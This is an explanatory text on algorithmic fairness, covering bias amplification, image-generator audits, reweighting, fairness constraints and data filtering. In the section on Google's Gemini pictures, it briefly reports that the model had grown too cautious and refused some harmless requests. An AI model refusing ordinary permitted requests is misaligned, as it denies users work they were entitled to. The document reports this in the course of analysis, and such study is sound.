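Some people would go further and require the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. American hiring guidelines contain a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which an employer may face liability if it hires from one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. In the earlier example of unequal schooling, an employer who hired exactly the people able to do the job would take 50% of A and 30% of B. B's rate is 60% of A's, so the employer would fail the test without misjudging anyone.

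Hertweck and colleagues ask what could justify such a requirement. One argument is that losing a job because of a faulty test is unfair, since the person is not responsible for the fault. Nobody chooses the circumstances they grow up in either, so losing a job because of a bad school seems equally unfair. This suggests a rule that selection rates should be equal if and only if groups are born with equal potential and either faulty measurement or unjust circumstances produced the later differences between them. Hertweck and colleagues think this is the most plausible rule of its kind, but reject it because of two counterexamples.

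In one hypothetical case, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in a "green" group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop a severe disease before birth. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disease but leaves the child with regular migraines. A perfect test shows who needs the treatment, so doctors will treat more of the green group. Equalizing treatment rates would mean leaving some sick children untreated or needlessly giving some healthy children migraines. Nobody has any reason to want equal rates here, even though the groups had equal potential and the cause of the difference was unjust.

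The other example involves no injustice. After a flood, a rescue service sends drones to where they are likely to save the most people, which is the crowded city, where most of the "orange" group lives, rather than the suburbs, where most of the "green" group lives. Someone in the orange group might then be ten times as likely to survive as someone in the green group. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the service should make the groups' chances more equal even if it saves somewhat fewer lives. They admit that this example is less conclusive, since some people would want to save as many lives as possible.

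If both examples are sound, knowing the cause of a group difference is not enough to decide whether selection rates should be equal. We also have to ask how selection affects the people selected. Everyone stranded on a roof wants a drone to come, but the treatment benefits only those who need it. Loans fall in between because they help most borrowers and hurt some. Equal rates are therefore easier to defend for rescue, or for a place on a training course, than for credit.

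How a decision-maker equalizes the rates also matters. The bank could refuse half of A's applicants with savings, so that it approves 40% of each group. This would help nobody in B and deny loans to 380 people in A who would have repaid. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses it to question whether unequal outcomes between groups are unjust in themselves, and adds that justice concerns individuals more than group averages.

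Alternatively, the bank could approve all 400 of B's applicants with savings and 400 of the 600 without. About 300 of the extra borrowers would repay and 100 would default, and the bank would give up $40,000, a third of its profit. It would also lend to people without savings in B but refuse people without savings in A, who are exactly as likely to repay. The argument for doing so is that B has a history of being excluded and that the loans could help stop the exclusion from continuing. Developers who alter the training data to produce equal rates need the same justification.

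Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the loans that do most to raise the disadvantaged group's scores. This avoids lending to people whom a loan would probably hurt, but it works only if someone can predict how loans will affect borrowers.

All these policies assume that the bank can only give each applicant the same loan or refuse it, an assumption that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. In the example, people without savings default because they lose a job or fall ill and cannot make payments. If the bank let them pause payments, and half of those who would have defaulted recovered in time, their chance of default would fall from 25% to 12.5%, which is below the bank's cut-off. As long as the pauses cost it less than about $25 a loan, the bank could lend to everyone in both groups without losing money on any set of borrowers,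 and its predictions would still be accurate.

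## When a model exaggerates its data

A model's output can show a larger difference between groups than its training data does, which researchers call bias amplification. Even a model trained on accurate records can exaggerate the differences in them, so it is wrong to say, as people often do, that AI only mirrors society.

### How guessing exaggerates a difference

Suppose a data set contains 1,000 photographs of people cooking, and 67% of them show women. A classifier has to label each cook as a woman or a man. In half the pictures the cook is clearly visible, and the classifier is always right. In the other half the cook is out of focus, and the only clue is that the person is cooking. Women make up 67% of each half.

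| Rule for the 500 unclear pictures | Correct guesses | Labelled "woman", all 1,000 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "woman" for a random 67% | 279 | 67% | 78% |
| Always say "woman" | 335 | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The first rule preserves the ratio in the data, but the second makes fewer mistakes, so training favours it. The classifier then makes all its mistakes on men, labelling half of them as women. More pictures of the same kind would not help, because "woman" would still be the best guess. The bank with thin credit files did the same thing when it predicted that everyone in group B would repay, turning a true repayment rate of 80% into a predicted rate of 100%.

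Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, trace the idea to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues. It found amplification in models that predict several labels at once, including a person's gender. Seshadri and colleagues adapt its measure, in percentage points:

amplification = |share in output − 50| − |share in training data − 50|

For the cooking pictures this is 33.5 − 17, or 16.5 points.

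A model can turn a small imbalance in its data into a much larger one in its predictions. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when features barely distinguish two labels, even the best possible classifier may almost always predict the more common label, even if it is only slightly more common. For example, if 51% of cooking pictures showed women but no picture was clear enough to tell whether the cook was a man or a woman, a model would be most accurate if it answered "woman" every time.

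A model can also use a person's group as a shortcut for predicting something else. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an image task with controlled, artificial biases. Models amplified these biases mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing they had to predict. For example, a model might have to tell cooking from car repair after training on equal numbers of pictures of each, with women in 67% of the cooking pictures and 33% of the repair pictures. If it can recognise the person's sex but not the activity, its best guess is "cooking" for every woman and "repair" for every man.

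Hall and colleagues also found that amplification varied during training and was related to the amount of data and the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) describes mathematically how a model's design interacts with group imbalance and label noise. Two models can therefore exaggerate the same data by different amounts.

### Output, training data and workforce

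An image generator makes a new picture for each request, so it doesn't have to settle on one best guess. It could in principle show women as often as its training pictures do. Checking whether it does so requires figures that people often confuse. These are for engineers:

| Where the engineers appear | Women |
|---|---|
| Pictures made by Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator | 10% |
| Its training pictures | 25% |
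| American workforce | 16% |

The first two figures come from Seshadri and colleagues, and the third from official statistics cited in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). The training pictures overstate women's share of the workforce by 9 points, which is statistical bias in the data. The output is 15 points below the training pictures, which looks like amplification by the model. Comparing only the output with the workforce would miss both gaps and show women under-represented by 6 points.

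### What captions leave out

Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures in LAION-5B, a public web collection. For each of 62 occupations, Seshadri and colleagues sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, then generated 500 pictures from each of four plain prompts, such as a request for a photo of an engineer's face. On average, the output appeared 12.6 points more skewed than the training data.

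Much of this gap came from differences in wording between the training captions and the test prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. The test prompts never mentioned gender. Among training pictures of engineers, women appeared in 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The model also showed women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, the same share as in the training pictures whose captions were most like the prompt.

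| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.7 points |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because words such as "female mechanic" already specify the gender. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.1 points. The averages also leave out occupations in which the training data leaned towards one gender and the output towards the other. Even so, most of the apparent amplification disappeared once the texts were comparable.

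This affects the remedy, though it doesn't help a user who asks for "an engineer" and still gets a woman only one time in ten. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise women's share of the training data but might do little for prompts that don't mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the way people prompt the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a developer who wants a generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in labour statistics. They write that matching the training data to those statistics is not enough, and that no current training method achieves the goal.

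### Image generators against labour statistics

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial generator's training data, so most audits compare its output with the workforce. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial generators in the summer of 2025 with prompts for 75 professions:

| Professions | Men in American workforce | Men in pictures |
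|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 81% | 93% |
| Mixed | 50% | 68% |
| Typically female | 17% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, but a general tilt towards men fits the figures better than an exaggeration of both male and female stereotypes. Men appeared slightly more often in the pictures of typically female professions than they do in those jobs, though chance could explain the difference. Not every model tilted towards men. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of typically male professions and 37.5% of typically female ones, a smaller contrast than in the workforce. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool, and used language models to look up the labour figures.

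Gupta and Brown found a stronger skew toward men in four generations of Stable Diffusion. Across 20 occupations, women's share of the pictures averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the version. Even for jobs held mostly by women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. The third version was the most skewed and the fourth the least, so newer versions were not steadily better.

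Which workforce figure to use is debatable. Gupta and Brown compare pictures of a "scientist" with a category that is 48% female, but women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. Their conclusion holds even against the figure for physicists, because no version showed women in more than 18% of the pictures and most showed far fewer. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* points out that many studies treat labour statistics as the truth and any departure from them as unfair. Choosing that standard means deciding what the pictures are for, as with the search results for "CEO".

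Other audits disagree. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found no more gender bias in five generators than in German employment statistics, although they could match occupations to the official sectors only roughly. Three studies of doctors, *Seeing Is Believing?*, *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* and *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, also reached different results:

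| Doctors | Women in workforce | Women in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, England | 53% | 14% (Deep AI), 21% (Microsoft Designer) |
| Adult critical care, United States | 27% | 78% (DALL-E 3), 20% (Stable Diffusion 3.0), 9% (Midjourney 6.0) |
| Ophthalmologists, United States | 27% | 31% (AI pictures overall) |

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed far too many women among critical care doctors. But *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish statistics, found that only 3.2% of the model's pictures of gender-balanced occupations showed women. OpenAI's handling of prompts may partly explain these results. Biderman and colleagues report that the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts for an earlier version, DALL-E 2. An audit of a finished product measures the combined effect of such interventions and what the model learned from its data.

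### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial image generators with prompts such as "a person" and "someone", collecting 1,600 pictures from each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. Software classified about 96% of the faces as white. The OpenAI model's results varied greatly with wording. It showed men in 99% of pictures of "a human being" but women in 72.5% of pictures of "someone". About half of all people are women, so the two models depart from the population in opposite directions.

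A model can also exaggerate differences in how it depicts people. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned looks. Software trained on human ratings then scored the faces for attractiveness. On the two main measures, white faces scored higher than Black faces by 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in photographs of real people, and by 0.61 and 0.74 in generated pictures.

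A fixed bias towards white faces in the software can't explain the increase, because it would have produced the same gap in both sets. But the photographs came from research collections, not from the generators' training data, so the models may have widened the gap or may have learned from pictures in which it was already wide.

Language models can also diverge from their data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined which gender a model assumed for people in various occupations. The odds that it assumed a woman roughly tripled over the later stages of training. By the end, it assumed women more often than their share of the workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Yet in the examples used for the first of those later stages, most mentions of the occupations were associated with men.

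### A faithful copy of a distorted record

A model that doesn't exaggerate its data will still misrepresent the world if the data does. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from the collection behind Stable Diffusion. They could download fewer than half the pictures, and found 79,902 usable faces in them. The classifier FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace labelled more than 70% as male. Both classifiers labelled 50% to 60% as white.

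Women were also over-represented among younger faces and men among older ones, with the change at about age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace. In most countries women outlive men, so a set of pictures that matched the population would contain more old women than old men. A generator that copied LAION-5B exactly would produce more old men than old women. Men were also over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones, which fits a stereotype about emotion.

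Part of this distortion starts with what people put online. Balestri cites a 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, which found that gender bias was stronger in pictures than in text on sites such as Google and Wikipedia. But pictures do not always underrepresent women. In the study of ophthalmologists, women appeared in 36% of search engine pictures but made up 27% of the profession's American workforce. The training pictures of engineers also overstated women's share.

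Gupta and Brown audited generators using DeepFace, which found more men than FairFace did in the same LAION-5B faces, so some of the excess of men they report could come from the classifier. They checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, so classifier error is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points or more.

### Training on a model's own output

Generated pictures and text end up on the web, where developers collect training data. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes this as a loop in which biased output becomes data for the next model. It resembles the loop in which police are sent to places where earlier patrols recorded arrests, but the result depends on how much each model exaggerates its data and how much original data remains in the training set.

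Suppose women make up 30% of the original pictures of some occupation, and every model shows women 4 points less often than its training data does. These invented figures compare two ways of training its successors:

| Model | Women in output, if each successor trains only on the last model's output | Women in output, if half its data is original |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 26% |
| Second | 22% | 24% |
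| Third | 18% | 23% |
| Fifth | 10% | 22% |

Keeping the original pictures stops the decline at 22%, while training only on model output lets it continue. If the models did not exaggerate, the share would stay near 30% in both columns, apart from chance variation. Recycling output therefore preserves an existing distortion, but makes it steadily worse only if the models amplify it at each step. Biderman and colleagues consider it an open question whether synthetic data compounds bias in practice or just makes it harder to detect.

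A model's output can also affect later data by changing people's decisions. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 Americans assessed applicants for a customer service job. Some saw profiles with AI-generated faces mixed in among the real candidates, while others saw only real candidates. The first group recommended 72.5% of the real candidates for interview, and the second recommended 77.4% of the same candidates. The researchers had chosen especially attractive generated faces, so ordinary output may have a weaker effect. But if an employer used such decisions as training labels, generated faces could influence a hiring model that had not been trained on them.

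## Changing data that records injustice

Developers can change data before training to try to keep a model from learning an unjust pattern. If people are missing or labels are wrong, the changes should make the data match the world more closely. But when accurate records describe an unjust world, someone has to decide what the data should look like instead.

Suppose again that an employer's records show 50% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified. A developer could raise B's figure to 50%, bring both groups to 40%, or leave the figures alone because only 30% of B can do the job today. The records give no reason to choose one of these options over the others.

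Favier and colleagues describe the target as a fair world, an imagined population that meets a chosen criterion. One criterion is that every group has the same share of qualified people. Another is that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. The second criterion allows the share of qualified people to differ between groups if their features differ. Even after someone has chosen a criterion and assumed a type of bias, many different distortions could have produced the same data, and choosing among them takes information from outside the data.

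### Reweighting the records

In 2012 Kamiran and Calders published a method that leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the weight for a person with a certain group and label as:

weight = (share of records from the group × share of records with the label) / share of records with both

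The top line is the share we would expect if group and label were unrelated. With 1,000 people in each group, half the records come from B. Qualified people make up 40% of all records, so we would expect qualified members of B to make up 20%. Their actual share is 15%, so each of their records gets a weight of 20/15, or 1.33.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
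| A, unqualified | 500 | 1.2 | 600 |
| B, qualified | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| B, unqualified | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Both groups are now at 40%. That figure is the average of the original records, so nobody had to justify it. If group A had supplied 90% of those records, the same formula would have set both groups at 48%.

The 30% figure for B could have come from missing people, wrong labels or unequal schooling, and the weights are the same in each case. Work history predicts ability as in the earlier examples, and half of each group has a strong one, except that in the schooling case only a sixth of B does. This is what a model that uses group membership would estimate before and after reweighting:

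| | Strong history | Weak history |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 20% |
| Group A | 80% → 73% | 20% → 14% |
| Group B, people missing | 63% → 73% | 10% → 14% |
| Group B, labels wrong | 48% → 59% | 12% → 18% |
| Group B, schooling unequal | 80% → 86% | 20% → 28% |

If people are missing from the data, reweighting gives equally good candidates from A and B equal estimates, as the employer wants. Favier and colleagues show that reweighting exactly reverses selection bias when the overall share of qualified people in the data is correct. In this example the share is 40% instead of 50%, so the estimates are equal for both groups but too low.

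If the labels are wrong, strong candidates from B still rank well below equally strong ones from A after reweighting, because reweighting does not identify the people whom the assessors mislabelled. Of B's 700 members recorded as unqualified, 200 are qualified, but they get the same weight of 0.86 as the other 500. Favier and colleagues make this point about the hospital that used spending to measure need. Evening out the labels between groups is not enough, they argue, because changing the wrong patients' labels can take the data further from the truth. Replacing the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, corrects the individual records.

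If schooling was unequal, reweighting replaces correct estimates with wrong ones. It may also leave the share of each group that gets interviewed unchanged. An employer that interviews anyone with an estimate of at least 70% would still interview half of group A and a sixth of group B.

Ionescu and colleagues measured the harm this does when the labels are accurate and the groups really differ. They ran 3,000 simulations in which a minority, making up a fifth of the population, had a condition at a rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. After reweighting, a standard model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. The gap in false negative rates between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less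 than 0.1 percentage points in all six types of model they tested, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice the additional missed cases.

Small groups bear most of this cost because of how the weights move a model's estimates. In a simple model that uses group membership, the shift is:

shift in a group's log-odds = log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's rate

The largest group has the most influence on the overall rate, so its estimates change little. In the simulations, estimates for the group with the higher rate fell by 0.26 when it was the minority and by 0.07 when it was the majority.

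Whether the shift does harm depends on why the recorded rates differ. Ionescu and colleagues discuss depression after childbirth. American clinics are less likely to screen women from ethnic minorities for it. If a minority has more cases and clinics record them accurately, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk and leaves more women without help. If clinics miss many of the group's cases, the recorded rate is too low, and reweighting may partly correct it.

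### When a fairness constraint recovers the right answer

A developer can also leave the data alone and impose a fairness constraint, a rule that the model's decisions must satisfy for both groups. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that whether such a rule reduces accuracy, as people often assume, depends on which labels count as correct. They simulated data in which qualification was unrelated to group, corrupted the labels, and trained models with increasingly strong fairness constraints. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones.

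Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a stronger result for a rule called equal opportunity, under which qualified people in both groups must have the same chance of acceptance. Let r be group B's share of the population and η the error rate of the best possible model. As before, a and b are the chances that a qualified and an unqualified member of B enter the data, and m is the chance that assessors mark a qualified entrant as unqualified. The most accurate model that satisfies the rule on the biased data is also the best model for the real population if:

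(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)·a·(1 − 2m) − η·b] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)·b − η·a·(1 − 2m)] > 0

If B is a quarter of the population, the best model is wrong 20% of the time, nobody is missing and m is 0.4, then the two expressions equal 0.44 and 0.64, so the developer recovers the best model. When B is a quarter of the population or less, the conditions hold however severe the bias is, as long as the best model's error rate, η, is below one third.

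The rule works because the errors are random. If assessors mislabel a random 40% of B's qualified members, the other 60% are still typical of the whole qualified group, so a model's acceptance rate is the same for both. A model trained on badly biased labels might make the fewest apparent mistakes by rejecting everyone in B, but the rule would then require it to reject everyone in A as well, and A's labels are accurate enough that this would add too many apparent mistakes. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting, and extend the result to cases where outcomes are harder to predict for some people than for others.

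Requiring equal selection rates is less reliable. On a skewed sample like the employer's, even a perfect model seems to favour one group, and forcing the rates to match makes the model worse. Wick and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the gap between groups on a large, undistorted, unlabelled sample of people. An employer could do the same by recording the features of a random sample of B, without finding out who is qualified.

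Liao and Naghizadeh examined which fairness rules a model still satisfies in the real population after training on data that records some qualified members of B as unqualified. Equal selection rates and equal opportunity still held. Equal false positive rates did not, because developers measure them on people recorded as unqualified, who now include some of B's qualified members.

Blum and Stangl also analyse a form of reweighting that differs from Kamiran and Calders' method. It raises the weight of only B's qualified members, until the qualified share of B matches that of A. If those shares start at 50% for A and 30% for B, the weight is 2.33. In the history with wrong labels, this raises the estimate for B's strong candidates from 48% to 68% and for its weak ones from 12% to 24%. Both new estimates are still wrong, but an employer that hires candidates with estimates above 50% now makes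 the correct decision about both strong and weak candidates.

Even this version can fail when people are missing and labels are wrong at once. Suppose a quarter of A's members and a quarter of B's 400 members are qualified. Two-thirds of B's 300 unqualified members are missing from the data, and assessors wrongly label half of its 100 qualified members as unqualified. The data then holds 200 members of B, and a quarter of them, 50 people, are labelled "qualified". This share matches A's, so the method changes nothing, although half of B's qualified members have the wrong label.

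All of these recoveries assume that the groups are equally qualified, and Wick and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy where they are not. If B had worse schools, the groups would be equally qualified only in an imagined population where both groups had the same schools. A model accurate for that population would select about 500 members of B, 200 of whom could not yet do the job.

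### How the methods compare in practice

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested widely available fairness methods on four standard data sets and a synthetic one. They removed or mislabelled some of the disadvantaged group's training records in 110 ways and left the test data unchanged. Many of the methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Plain logistic regression, a simple formula with no fairness rule, often beat most of them on both measures when it was trained on the original data. A few methods, including Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, lost little accuracy or fairness.

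This is good evidence that correct data helps more than most later corrections. It is weaker evidence about injustice, because the original benchmarks are assumed to be correct. One of them, COMPAS, records arrests rather than crimes, so a method could do well on this test by reproducing police bias.

In simulations, Favier and colleagues found that reweighting did worse than their theory predicted, even on selection bias. They suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, respond weakly to weights.

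### Swapping the group in a sentence

For text, developers often use counterfactual augmentation, which copies a sentence and swaps the words that identify a group, so "The engineer finished his shift" becomes "The engineer finished her shift". *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for such methods, distinguishes a two-sided version that keeps both sentences from a one-sided version that discards the original.

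Suppose 100 sentences about engineers use "he" 84 times and "she" 16 times. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped produces 200 sentences, 100 with each pronoun. A developer who wants to keep the data the same size has to swap only half of each group, because swapping every sentence and discarding the originals would reverse the imbalance. Both methods aim for an even split. That may suit a system that ranks job applicants, but a system that answers questions about the workforce would wrongly learn that half of engineers are women.

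The method can work well on a narrow task. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier's accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between sentences about men and sentences about women. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronouns swapped cut the gap to 0.7 points and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

Swapping words for one group with words for another works less well when the group matters to the meaning. Swapping the sexes in "Women could not vote" turns a true statement about an injustice into a false one about men. Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, warn that simple swaps ignore social context and can produce text unlike anything people write, which makes a model worse at language in general. They add context to the new sentences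 and discard those that the model rates as poor.

Choosing the replacement word is harder for age than for sex. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to pick the most natural option from a list, so that "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" instead of "oldmen researcher". But "senior" can also mean high-ranking, so the new sentence may describe someone's rank rather than their age.

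### Balancing pictures and filtering text

Balancing a set of pictures takes simple arithmetic once someone has chosen what share each group should have. If 125 of 500 pictures of engineers show women, a developer who wants half can discard 250 pictures of men, add 250 of women, or count each existing picture of a woman three times. Discarding pictures loses information about men, and counting the same pictures repeatedly adds no new information about women.

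Equal numbers can also leave a stereotype in place. The women pictured in the web collection LAION-5B were more often young and smiling than the men were. A developer who added more pictures from the same source would get more young, smiling women, and an image generator could learn to show female engineers as young and smiling. Captions matter too, as the comparison of Stable Diffusion with its training data showed.

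Filtering removes text instead of rebalancing it. Developers delete hostile passages so that a model will not learn to imitate them. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering made a model's output safer but lowered its scores on other tests. Filtering can also remove text by or about the people the hostility targets. For example, blocklists of sexual words delete non-pornographic writing by sex educators and gay people.

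The audit by Stranisci and colleagues suggests that such lists flag text for its vocabulary more than for its hostility. The blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of the sentences they examined that mentioned Central Americans, while two classifiers trained to recognise toxic or abusive language flagged only 8.1% and 0.4%. The human annotators would have kept one passage that automated systems marked for removal, a film review mentioning a drag queen based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

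The filters also missed hostile text. Nearly 3,000 sentences passed all four even though MD-Judge, a model that screens chatbot inputs and outputs, classed them as toxic or demeaning. Such screening models can also repeat a filter's effect after training. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, flagged 68.3% of sentences about transgender people and 43.6% of those about cisgender people. A developer who uses both a filter and a screening model may remove much of what a chatbot could learn about a group, then block much of the chatbot's output about that group.

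Choosing what to filter out of training data also affects what a model learns about history. Testimony about racist violence often quotes the attackers' words. If a filter deletes that testimony, the model learns fewer slurs but also less about the violence.

### Bias below the surface

A correction can remove the bias that a test measures and leave the rest intact. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this for word embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig*, which examined two methods meant to remove gender bias by making words such as "nurse" no closer to words for women than to words for men. The methods achieved that, but "nurse" still lay close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women. A program could still infer a word's stereotypical gender from its neighbours.

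Biderman and colleagues see the same weakness in OpenAI's additions to DALL-E 2 prompts. The additions made the pictures more varied but did not change the model. They also recall that Google Photos once labelled Black people as gorillas. After years of trying to fix the cause, Google stopped the software from identifying primates at all.

A surface correction can still be useful when the only harm comes from what a user sees, because changing the output removes that harm. It fails when the developer did not anticipate the prompt, the task or the user's wording.

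### Google's Gemini pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era and added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

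Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, writes that Google had tuned the app's image feature, which ran on a model called Imagen 2, to show a range of people, and that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also grown too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Many people treat this as a case of overcorrected training data, but Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, does not blame the training data. The account does not explain how the tuning worked, so Google may have changed prompts, trained the model further or done both.

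The failure came from applying one target to every request. Google's users live all over the world, so someone who asks for a picture of football players may welcome a mixture of people, but a request for the Founding Fathers is for a picture of particular men. A diverse version also misrepresents the injustice, because it shows people in a political assembly that excluded them.

### Before or after pretraining?

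Developers of language models can intervene in pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, or in the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked stereotypes through more than 780 saved versions of models. They gave each version pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and recorded how often it assigned the stereotype a higher probability. In a small version of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, this rate rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including during instruction training.

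Yahia and colleagues also compared the internal workings of several models before and after later training. They copied internal signals from one version into the other and found that later training largely preserved the patterns behind the stereotyped preferences. They conclude that effective remedies have to start in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning errors, a few of which involve social stereotypes, though it compared only two base models.

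Developers may know when a bias forms without knowing which data would prevent it. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text and found no mixture that was consistently better. Removing Reddit made gender scores more neutral on both of their tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the tenth of documents rated highest for quality raised the bias score on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Chance may explain some of these differences, since ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 19 points on stereotypes about physical appearance, though by only 4 points on the test as a whole.

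The developers had not designed those mixtures to reduce stereotypes, and the later training also had other aims. So the comparison does not show that deliberate curation fails, or that later training aimed at a stereotype would fail. In the study of occupations described earlier, later training did change behaviour, roughly tripling the odds that a model assumed a worker was a woman. But that study recorded which gender a model assumed, whereas Yahia and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability, and one can change without the other.

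The evidence favours acting early against associations that a model will use in many unforeseen ways, but nobody has a reliable method for doing so, and retraining a large model is expensive. For a specific behaviour that a developer can define and test, it is more practical to start with later training.

### Changing the decision, the help or the institution

Some of these corrections can be made without altering the data. Favier and colleagues point out that adjusting a model's scores separately for each group leads to the same decisions as setting a separate cut-off for each group. Sharma and Deshpande similarly describe the most accurate model under equal opportunity as a pair of cut-offs.

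In the history with wrong labels, assessors recorded only 60% of B's qualified members as qualified, so a true chance of 50% appears in the data as 30%. An employer that hires members of B above 30% and members of A above 50% makes the right decisions without changing any records. The employer still has to know how many labels are wrong, but anyone can see a cut-off of 30% and ask why it was chosen, while a weight of 1.33 is hidden in the training. Ionescu and colleagues also suggest separate cut-offs for hospitals that want to miss equal shares of each group's cases, because cut-offs directly affect which cases are missed. Cut-offs and weights both raise the moral question of whether to make selection rates equal.

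When unequal schooling has left fewer members of B qualified for a job, changing the cut-off doesn't qualify more of them. The employer could instead offer training to people with low scores. If it offered a course to the 700 members of B who are not yet qualified and 200 of them passed, half of the group would be qualified and the records would show it. Similarly, a court could offer a reminder or a lift, rather than jail, to people at high risk of missing a hearing, and a bank could let borrowers at high risk of default pause their payments. In each case, the prediction stays as accurate as before but is used to decide who gets help.

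Institutions can also change the conditions that the data records. A clinic that screens every new mother for depression finds cases it used to miss, so its next data set doesn't need weights to correct for them. Equal funding for schools would narrow the gap between A and B among future applicants. An employer can't equalize school funding alone, but it can drop a requirement that the job doesn't need, as the Duke Power Company had to do with its high school diploma requirement.

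## Telling which problem a data set has

An employer whose records show 50% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified needs to know why before it pays for a new sample, new assessors or a training course. Missing people, wrong labels and unequal schooling can each produce those figures, so the employer can't identify the cause from the percentages alone.

More columns might seem to help, because the three cases look different once the employer splits its records on group B by work history. In group A, 80% of people with a strong work history are qualified, compared with 20% of those with a weak one.

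| Members of B recorded as qualified | Strong history | Weak history | Odds, as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People missing | 63% | 10% | 0.43 and 0.43 |
| Labels wrong | 48% | 12% | 0.23 and 0.55 |
| Schooling unequal | 80% | 20% | 1 and 1 |

Favier and colleagues work out what a data set must look like under each combination of a fairness criterion and a type of bias, so that developers can check whether their assumptions are consistent. Suppose the employer assumes that a given work history means the same in both groups. Selection that depends only on group and outcome can't explain the second row, because it multiplies both odds by the same number. Simple labelling errors can't explain the first row, because the assessors would have had to mark minus 8% of B's unqualified members as qualified, which is impossible.

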